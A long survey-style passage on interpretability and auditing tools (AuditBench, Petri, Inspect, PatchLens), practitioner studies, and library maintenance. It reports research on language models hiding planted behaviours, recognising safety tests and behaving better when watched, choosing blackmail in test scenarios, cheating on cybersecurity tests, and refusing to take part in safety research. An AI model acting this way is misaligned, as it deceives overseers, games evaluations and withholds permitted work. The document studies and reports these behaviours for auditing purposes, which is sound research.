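An alternative method needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The software swaps every pair, measures the change and checks whether heads the agent grouped together are interchangeable. Groups from the human studies scored higher than random ones on all five circuits tested, and the agent's groups usually scored in between. The method tests only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

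Planting behaviours in a model gives auditing experiments a reliable answer key, but models used as investigators may eventually memorise it. AuditBench's list of behaviours is public, so later models could have seen it in training.

### Running an audit in Inspect or Petri

AuditBench has its own agent, but many evaluators run their tests in a shared framework. The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, describes an evaluation as a dataset that supplies inputs, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. The solver can be a single call to a model or an agent that uses tools over many turns. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

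An interpretability tool can go into either of the last two parts. Installing vLLM-Lens adds a model provider to Inspect that gives the tool access to the model's activations. The developers' announcement of *vLLM-lens* includes a short example of a lie-detection scorer. After a conversation ends, the scorer sends it back to the model, requests one more token and retrieves the residual stream at layer 21. It then applies a probe to these activations and records the average over all tokens as the score. Averaging keeps the code simple, but it would dilute a short lie in a long conversation, as it did for the harmful requests in Google DeepMind's tests.

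A developer can give an agent a tool by writing a Python function, such as one that returns the active SAE features for a prompt, and adding it to the list of tools for Inspect's built-in agent, `react`. The agent then decides when to call it. AuditBench's agents seldom called text completion, so a function that runs many prompts at once and filters the output before returning it would probably work better.

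Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the test conversation. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, such as playing a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for reckless plans. The auditor writes the system prompt and the user's messages for the model being tested, called the target, and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. If the target refuses to help empty a savings account for a sudden trip to Nevada, the auditor can return to an earlier point and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead, and the target has no record of the first attempt. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, citing particular messages.

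The judge also scores the audit itself, including how realistic the scenario was and whether the auditor did its job. Meridian Labs advises checking these scores first. Realism matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to reduce this suspicion, along with 70 new scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on for version 3 that runs the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code, with that software's own system prompt and tools.

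According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see its results as neutral. The results still depend on how an audit is set up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor draws out of a model can vary with the material the auditor has, such as a real codebase.

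Petri needs only the target model's inputs and outputs, so it works on closed models. If the target has open weights, users can combine Petri with vLLM-Lens, for example to put an activation oracle's answers alongside the conversation.

### Planted and naturally arising behaviours

Researchers can count how often an investigator misses a planted behaviour, but when an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, they cannot tell whether the model is safe or the tools are weak. Planted behaviours are therefore good for ranking tools under known conditions, but the ranking may not carry over to ordinary models. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this may make planted faults easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. However, training a model not to confess may make some planted faults harder to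 find than most natural ones.

The best test so far of whether the ranking carries over gave discouraging results for activation-reading tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real user conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30.

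They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs Claude could also consult an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. All three had helped in earlier experiments with planted behaviours, but here none led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. The result was the same with two other predictor models, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools' output usually included both the subject of the edit and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

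Karvonen and colleagues tested a narrower skill than auditing, because Claude already knew which behaviour to explain. They also excluded steering and activation patching, since a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. An auditor has no such restriction and can edit the prompt to see what changes, and a full investigation costs about $1 to $2. This makes the result worse for the tools in practice, because prompt editing is cheap and gives direct evidence of the cause.

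Another approach uses fine-tuning as the test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the usual parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily. They measure this as:

recovered share = score with limited parameters / score with all parameters

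An earlier search by Neil Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3-14B model they were based on, although Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven because they clearly showed their planted behaviour.

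The fine-tuning test doesn't require a prompt that triggers the behaviour, but the auditor has to suspect the behaviour already. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit.

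## Interviews and surveys of people who use the tools

In AuditBench, researchers set the task and installed and tuned the tools before the agents began. An engineer at a software company, however, has to find a library, get it working, decide whether to believe its output and then persuade colleagues to act on it. Most of what researchers know about these steps comes from interviews and surveys, usually with fewer than 50 practitioners each.

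### What people use

Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, including one who came through a referral, for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). They list ten interviewees from industry and five from universities in a table, but count nine practitioners and six researchers in their limitations section. One of the ten works at a start-up's research lab, which may explain the difference.

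Eight of the 15 interviewees had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six a gradient method such as integrated gradients. Dhaini and colleagues report that all 15 had used perturbation methods, but they may have reached that number by adding the SHAP and LIME counts, which would count anyone who used both twice. Most of the projects were classifiers, for example to detect hate speech or match CVs to jobs. The list of methods includes no activation patching, steering or sparse autoencoders, and several interviewees found that their usual methods needed too much computation for large language models.

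A more recent survey gives a similar picture. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that explainability research should give basic questions, such as what counts as an explanation and whom it helps, a higher priority than new ad-hoc methods, collected 43 responses. Nine respondents had used only models simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 24 worked in academia and six in industry. They could choose more than one kind of method:

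| Kind of method | Users, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Input attribution | 24 |
| Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| Counterfactuals (what would have changed the answer) | 9 |
| Explanations written by a language model | 8 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (internal computations) | 4 |
| Training-data attribution | 3 |

TransformerLens and NNsight mainly serve mechanistic work, which only four people reported, even though most of the group were academics. Researchers have different priorities. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. About 31% of the papers were mainly about concepts, 19% about mechanistic interpretability and 18% about input attribution.

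The survey wasn't limited to language models, and some of the 24 attribution users presumably worked with images or tables. Its results don't show how many engineers have tried TransformerLens on a chatbot.

### Are they satisfied?

Dhaini and colleagues asked 15 people whether the methods were sufficient for their goals, and 11 (73%) said no. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of 34 people said the method had helped significantly and 11 said moderately. Five said it had helped slightly, one said it hadn't helped, and two said the question didn't apply.

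These answers conflict less than they seem to, because a method can help a lot and still fall short of what someone needs, and a supplier to doctors needs more than a PhD student does. The samples are also too small to put much weight on either percentage. If the 15 interviewees were a random draw from all practitioners, 11 out of 15 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

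Dhaini and colleagues recruited interviewees through existing contacts, referrals and searches on sites such as LinkedIn, and 80 of the 94 people contacted did not take part. They warn readers not to generalise from their percentages. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that their survey over-represents people who found explanations useful, since those people may have been keener to respond.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to recruit practitioners for interviews. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and got one interview. Many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or similar concerns. Researchers may therefore hear least from the companies that use interpretability most seriously.

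Neither study reports asking people what they would have done without the tool, so even a larger sample of these self-reports couldn't show whether it changed any decision.

### Judging whether an explanation is right

The interviewees mostly wanted explanations so they could justify a model to somebody else, such as a client or a doctor who was afraid to rely on it. Debugging came second. They broadly agreed that an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it "actually reflects what the model does", in one interviewee's words, and simple enough for its reader. These requirements can conflict, because a short list of important words may be easy to follow only because it leaves out most of what the model did.

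Simplicity is fairly easy to check by showing the explanation to someone, but faithfulness is harder. Interviewees complained that there were no agreed metrics, no benchmarks for comparing methods and no correct explanations to compare against. Some suggested building datasets in which people mark the words that justify each answer. ferret already includes such data, but it can mislead because the marked words are the ones a person would rely on. If a model reaches the right answer for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will disagree with the human marks and score poorly.

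Moshkovitz and colleagues found the same difficulty in their survey, where 15 of the 34 said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Respondents could name several checks:

- Fifteen compared the explanation with expert knowledge.
- Thirteen ran sanity checks suited to the problem.
- Twelve used a quantitative metric.
- Four ran a user study.
- Eight did no check, and five of those assumed the explanation was correct because it matched what they expected.

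The most popular check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge, has the same flaw as the human marks. A faithful explanation of the hospital model that relies too heavily on patients' demographic details would list age or ethnicity where a doctor expects symptoms. A team using this check might reject that explanation even though it correctly revealed a problem with the model.

People also chose methods for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Eighteen of the 34 picked theirs because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and ten because rigorous research supported it. This gives library developers a lot of influence, since many people will use whatever is easiest to call. Existing libraries have solved much of the coding problem, as only four people couldn't find an off-the-shelf implementation. But 13 had trouble fitting the method into their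 existing workflow, and 15 struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users.

Research papers offer limited help with checking. In the Gemini count, 56% of the 617 papers claim to test faithfulness and 11% claim to have run a user study. Gemini recorded these claims without judging the quality of the tests. When Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions, they agreed with Gemini on 88%. An error rate of around one in eight is large relative to 11%, so the true share of papers with user studies could be noticeably different, though it is very unlikely to be high.

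### Misread charts

Watching people use a tool is more informative than asking them whether they understand it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they ran into at work. They then planted those problems in a dataset and watched 11 other data scientists look for them.

The models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used charts of an interpretable model from the InterpretML package, and five used SHAP with a more complex model. Each participant received a printed tutorial and a notebook that was already set up.

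| Planted fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One employer type entered under three names | 1 of 11 |

The notebook included a direct question about each of these columns. For age, participants had to describe how it relates to income using a chart with a spike at 38, but seven of the 11 didn't identify what caused the spike. They did much better on broader questions. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might fail today, which a person can work out without a chart.

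Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and some did so even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. More experienced people were less prone to this. Participants tended to trust the tools partly because they were publicly available and produced charts at all.

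The experiment is the best evidence here of what people do with a tool, but it used tables of data instead of text. It also had no group working with only the raw data, so it is unclear whether the charts led people to find more faults or fewer. SHAP's charts for text mostly colour the words of a sentence, so they are simpler than its charts for tables, and people may misread them in different ways.

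### Fitting a tool into a team's work

An explanation usually has to pass between several people before anyone acts on it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) describes the roles people in an organisation take in interpretability work, based on accounts from 22 practitioners. In *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues studied how 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company discovered and adopted new interpretability methods. They found that people with very different tasks ran into nearly identical problems, caused by how they formulated the question, the social nature of the investigation, and the lack of standard practice. A better library could help standardise practice, but it can't do much to help people formulate their questions well.

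In interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, people also complained that developers had stopped maintaining some of the packages they depended on. They wanted explanation methods for text generation as well as classification, although Inseq and Captum both supported generation by 2023. They may not have known about these tools, or may have found them unsuitable. In one example, an engineer who knew no medicine had to interpret an explanation of a model's decisions on medical texts, and couldn't tell whether the highlighted words made sense.

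Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluated language-model systems for representational harms, meaning outputs that stereotype, demean or ignore a social group. The public tools they discussed were datasets, benchmarks and classifiers such as Llama Guard, and none of the examples was an interpretability library. Every interviewee had decided against a public tool at least once, usually because they doubted that it measured the right thing or because it didn't fit their product. One said that after running a tool "you end up with a number", and then somebody has to decide at what point the number becomes a problem. Similar difficulties would probably arise with interpretability libraries. For example, someone using SHAP would also have to decide whether a score of 0.35 is a problem.

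Some practitioners also put off measuring a harm if they couldn't already see how to reduce it. This is a stricter standard than most interpretability papers have to meet, because it requires a likely remedy before the problem is even measured. By this standard, a product team would be interested in a probe that detects dishonesty only if it already knew what to do with flagged answers, such as sending them to a person for review.

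Organisations also created barriers. One interviewee's employer had promised customers not to disclose their data to outside services, which would rule out sending it in prompts to a shared server such as NDIF. Another interviewee's employer preferred a software-testing approach and wanted about 30 cases that must never fail, but it wasn't clear how to derive such a list from a large benchmark. Other interviewees wrote their own tests because they had no time to search for existing ones.

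Writing one's own tool has since become easier. For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) received 228 sign-ups for a study of how people debug neural networks, and after filtering had interviewed four academic researchers. One knew about the available tools but preferred to refine code written by ChatGPT. If a chatbot can write a hook in seconds, a library's tests become a better reason to use it than the typing it saves, because generated code can also fail silently. Another interviewee distrusted all-in-one packages, reasoning that each added function brings another assumption that may stop holding.

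Zohra and Johnson's participants said that current tools often reveal that something is wrong without helping them find the cause. Four interviews are too few to show how common this problem is, but their account fits the larger survey, where more people had trouble interpreting results than obtaining them.

### A workshop for philosophers

Orgad and colleagues say outsiders rarely adopt these methods partly because they require specialist knowledge. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how far people can get without it by running a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research. The students followed a notebook tutorial on the logit lens, using NDIF to run Llama-3.1-8B, and then explored a question of their own.

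Ten students finished this exercise, and nine found something potentially interesting. One gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not see how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. Another student produced too many charts to read them all.

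The code caused some of the trouble, since students had to chain Python calls even to answer simple questions. The heatmap of layers and words was also an obstacle, because ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps. Many students wanted to do more than observe. Several described, without prompting, a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows, which is what activation patching does. Some said their trust in the results came from the facilitators.

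Lincroft and colleagues used these observations, along with earlier research, to design a browser tool also named PatchLens:

| Difficulty | Design goal |
|---|---|
| Activations have no readable form, and heatmaps assume experience | Show each activation as words, at its own layer and position |
| Running a method is only part of an experiment | Begin with guided experiments |
| Beginners can't tell a null result from a broken tool | Test the guided prompts in advance |
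| Results don't come with their limits attached | Explain the method and its limits beside each result |
| The model doesn't behave like a familiar chatbot | Use large open-weight models and explain the differences first |

The user types two prompts, and PatchLens shows a grid of words for each. To patch an activation, the user drags its cell from one grid to the other. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, moving one activation at layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the predicted city from Rome to Paris. The tool patches one position at a time and can't sweep over all layers, so users can't map where the model stores the information.

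An early version of PatchLens scored 51.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire in a pilot with ten other philosophy students. The usual benchmark is 68. Lincroft and colleagues moved more guidance into the tool and then ran a controlled study with 61 people recruited online, who had no formal background in AI. Of these, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive page that explains how a small model works.

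The PatchLens group answered 7.44 of 13 knowledge questions correctly on average, and the Transformer Explainer group answered 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.22-point difference runs from 2.78 in Transformer Explainer's favour to 0.34 in PatchLens's, so the study doesn't settle which tool teaches more, but it rules out a large advantage for PatchLens. Leaving out one question that used the word "weights", which PatchLens's tutorial doesn't teach, narrowed the gap to 0.91.

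Other results favoured PatchLens. Its users reported slightly lower mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8 for Transformer Explainer. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the other tool's 29. Part of that difference arises because PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example. PatchLens's usability score rose to 59.1, still below the benchmark.

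PatchLens users also rated themselves slightly higher on average than the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), although they answered fewer questions correctly. Lincroft and colleagues didn't test this difference question by question, but it resembles the misplaced confidence that Kaur and colleagues saw among data scientists. It is also a reason to be careful with surveys in which people judge their own understanding.

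Participants in the study learned how language models produce text, but nobody asked them to find a fault, choose between two models or decide whether to trust an answer. PatchLens lets people who can't program use patching, but it is untested whether a clinician or policy official would do anything differently after using it.

### Reviews and citations

Researchers can also study usefulness through papers and their reviews, which doesn't require finding willing interviewees. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Counting papers that only one reviewer flagged may push the figure up, but the share in the whole field is probably higher, because people chose to submit to a workshop on this theme. The reviewers judged what the papers proposed and couldn't know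 whether anyone would act on it.

Researchers describe their own work more favorably. In the Gemini count, about 76% of the 617 papers claimed to show a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance.

For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading language-technology conferences, surveyed 138 people in the field and annotated 556 papers by hand. They found that researchers outside interpretability often cite its papers, build on its findings and consider it important for progress. But Orgad and colleagues interpret the same study as showing that this influence is mostly conceptual, and that most citations don't credit interpretability with a change to a model's training, architecture or evaluation.

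Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both papers, so the papers probably differ only in emphasis. A field can give other researchers vocabulary and ideas that they use, but seldom change what they build.

Both kinds of evidence are about researchers. If a company fixed its model after looking at a SHAP chart, a citation graph would not show it unless someone there wrote a paper about it.

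## Reports from practice and the upkeep of the libraries

A few papers describe using these libraries in practice. A useful one would give the question somebody had, the library they used, what they found and the decision that changed as a result, but very few include the decision.

### Aviation notices and a search engine

In a 2026 case study, Vincent Mussot, François Hoofd, Fanny Jourdan and Antonin Poché applied Interpreto to NOTAMs, the short coded notices that aviation authorities use to warn pilots about closed runways, broken lights and similar hazards. Authorities issue over a million NOTAMs a year. "TWY A CLSD", for example, means that taxiway A is closed. Software that misreads a notice could miss a closure, so its users have good reason to ask which words it relied on.

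Hoofd, Jourdan and Poché also developed the library, and Hoofd works at Thales Avionics. *Interpreto* cites the study as evidence that the library is accessible and useful in practice. It describes the setting as industrial but reports no findings or resulting decisions. The case shows that people who know the library well can apply it to specialised text, which is easier than getting an airport's own engineers to do so.

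For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) gave a toolkit to people who hadn't built it. The toolkit offers 13 methods through one web page. Ten are benchmarks and behavioural tests, and the other three are SHAP, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, which passes a prediction's score back through the layers to the input tokens.

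Eight engineers, researchers and data scientists each had about 30 minutes to find out what was wrong with a small language model. The model was part of a fictional search engine for students, and either summarised scientific papers or simplified them. Seven began with a baseline run and read some of the outputs. One participant later said that SHAP had helped confirm that the model wasn't working well, which the data and outputs had already suggested.

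Six of the eight participants needed outside help, for example from a chatbot, to understand a metric or a chart. Even when they knew what a metric measured, they didn't know what to do about a bad value. Nobody got past the early stages of diagnosis, and because the search engine was fictional, they had no product to fix or delay. All eight liked comparing runs side by side, which doesn't require access to a model's internals. Beekman designed the toolkit and analysed the sessions, and acknowledges that this may have influenced the results.

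### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only for the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by steering the model to suppress signs that it suspected an evaluation. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful. If the steering worked as intended, some of Claude's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

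The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeated the experiment on GLM-5, the open-weight model in which Read and colleagues had found evaluation gaming. The team made a steering vector from pairs of texts that differed in whether they suggested a test. It then put GLM-5 in a scenario where it could blackmail someone, and compared how often the model did so with and without being steered away from suspecting a test.

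The team also made control vectors from text pairs unrelated to testing, such as texts about where a book is. These vectors changed the blackmail rate just as much, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary.

Suppose GLM-5 chose blackmail in 10% of runs without steering and in 25% with the evaluation vector. That looks like evidence that the model had been hiding something. But if the book vector also gives 25%, then:

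effect specific to evaluation awareness = 25% − 25% = 0

Simply disturbing the model's activations would account for the 15-point rise. This result should lead evaluators to include control vectors. Orgad and colleagues wouldn't count that as actionable, because it is a decision within interpretability research. But control vectors could still prevent a worse decision, such as rejecting a model because of a steering result that any vector would have produced.

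Outside researchers have also studied much smaller models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) applied integrated gradients and probes to six open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 3 with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The smaller models mainly reacted to the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Rewriting the prompts to remove signs of a test and also steering the activations changed the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts, more than either method did alone. Singh and Chaudhary had chosen prompts that made the models strongly suspect a test, so the share would probably be lower on ordinary prompts.

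*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes similar probing and steering on six models with up to 49 billion parameters. None of this work needed permission from a developer, and anyone with enough hardware can check it.

### Audits inside the laboratories

Nobody outside Anthropic can run the book control on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. Readers have to rely on the controls the company chose to run and publish.

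Outside researchers have tested the same model's behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research. However, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in such research.

Souly and colleagues also examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use. Someone with access only to the outputs can measure that ability but can't suppress it to see whether the behaviour gets worse. So the finding about refusals is fairly secure, but the absence of sabotage could depend on the models recognising the simulation.

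The clearest case of a changed decision also comes from inside a company. Google DeepMind compared probes with language-model judges and then deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. It had the weights, engineers and authority to act on the result, all of which an outside auditor may lack.

### Why the published cases favour successes

Companies that try a library and abandon it rarely write a paper about it. Suppose 100 teams try a library and it helps ten of them. If five of those ten publish, but only two of the other 90 do, readers will see five successes in seven reports. They might conclude that the library works about 70% of the time, when it helped only 10% of the teams.

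People who write reports also often have a stake in the tools, as in the aviation study. Some negative results are published, such as the one on control vectors for GLM-5, but they mostly come from researchers, who can publish a failed experiment as a finding. A product team gains nothing by reporting that it spent a month on attribution scores without useful results.

Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, describe a bank whose loan officers receive an AI recommendation with the main risk factors behind it. Officers can follow, modify or override the recommendation. Ramachandram and colleagues advise the bank to document how the explanation influenced the final decision. Keeping such records for every application would let the bank count how often explanations changed the outcome, including the times they led an officer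 to a worse decision.

Researchers who survey the field are also cautious. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internal mechanisms can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They list false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of these methods.

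### Who can use these libraries

Most practitioners reach their model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. What they can do depends on what the interface returns:

| Access | What a practitioner can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Everything the libraries offer, including gradients, patching, probes and steering | Hardware, especially for the largest models |
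| API that returns probabilities | Occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values | Choosing sensible replacements for the words removed |
| API that returns only text | Repeat and edit prompts, read the model's written reasoning, run Petri | Many calls, and reasoning that may leave things out |

Attribution is still possible when the interface returns only text, but it takes far more calls. Scoring a system prompt as twenty paragraphs takes 21 calls when the interface returns probabilities. With only text, the user has to estimate how often an answer appears by sampling, perhaps 100 times for each version of the prompt, which makes 2,100 calls. Even then, if the answer appears about half the time, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between two versions could be chance. That is precise enough to find the paragraph that makes a support bot invent refund rules, but not to rank minor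 influences.

Records of what a model does can also reveal a lot. UK AISI analysed records of models attempting cybersecurity tests and found that every model sometimes tried to cheat. Across developers, more capable models didn't cheat more often. Models' written reasoning is less dependable. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, and warned that a model can be aware of this without writing it down.

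Reasoning ability complicates such comparisons. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the company Neo Research measured how often three Chinese models recognised a test and adjusted their answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better principles, so a buyer shouldn't treat it as evidence of honesty.

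Practitioners who need to inspect a model's internals can switch to one with open weights, though they may give up some capability. In a preliminary assessment in July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cybersecurity.

The work on GLM-5 weakens the old complaint that interpretability researchers study only less capable models, at least for those who can afford the hardware. But switching to an open model doesn't help someone who has to explain a particular answer from Claude or GPT. Two models with similar benchmark scores can have different faults, and Singh and Chaudhary's results suggest that even models from one family can recognise a test in different ways.

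### Upkeep

New open-weight models appear every few months, and a library that nobody updates soon works only on old ones. These updates can depend on very few people, as they do for TransformerLens. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, used the project-funding website Manifund to ask for donations of $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would pay for him to manage the library for the rest of the year.

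One supporter pointed out that over 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Sixty dollars from each would have covered the whole sum. Instead, Neel Nanda, who created the library, paid for two months. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

In February 2026 Meyer needed to step back, and Larson became the main maintainer. Larson was a software engineer with ten years' experience but had first contributed to the library only the previous autumn. Version 3.0 came out two months after he took over, so the handover went well. But Larson credits Meyer with designing the new system and calls his help in finishing it invaluable. Without that help, the redesign might have taken much longer.

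Version 3.0 also dropped two functions or options already marked for removal in version 2, along with four loading options, including one for loading only a model's first few layers. Short names such as "gpt2" still work but produce a warning, and the next major version will accept only full names such as "openai-community/gpt2". Larson may also remove the old hook names in version 4. Someone following a 2024 tutorial would then get several error messages. These are annoying but easy to notice, unlike the change in weight processing, which gives different numbers without an error message.

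Under version 2, requests for new models came in faster than contributors could add them. The adapters in version 3 should shorten the wait, but at release some frequently requested models still lacked one. Larson also had to work out how to load quantised models, which store their weights in fewer bits and so fit on smaller machines. Loading them matters most to people without a large computer cluster.

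Libraries also depend on each other. Interpreto uses NNsight to split models, NNsight wraps Hugging Face's models, and those run on PyTorch, so a change in any of them can break an Interpreto notebook. *vLLM-lens* compared tools and found that NNsight's vLLM version worked with only one release of vLLM and didn't support the latest models. Beekman had to leave out some methods because their libraries were incompatible with the rest of the toolkit.

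Other libraries have steadier backers than website donors. French public programmes and their industrial partners fund Interpreto, and a government body develops vLLM-Lens. But these backers set priorities to suit their own work. The vLLM-Lens team adds features as it finds uses for them, so a hospital or bank that needs something else may have to write it itself.

A practitioner who relies on a probe or steering vector for months should therefore save the version number of every library with it and repeat a known experiment, such as the capitals experiment, after each update. Suppose patching the country's vector recovered 0.75 of the logit difference between "Madrid" and "Rome" before an update and recovers 0.6 afterwards, with the same model and prompts. The drop then comes from the software, and the probe needs testing again before anyone acts on its scores.
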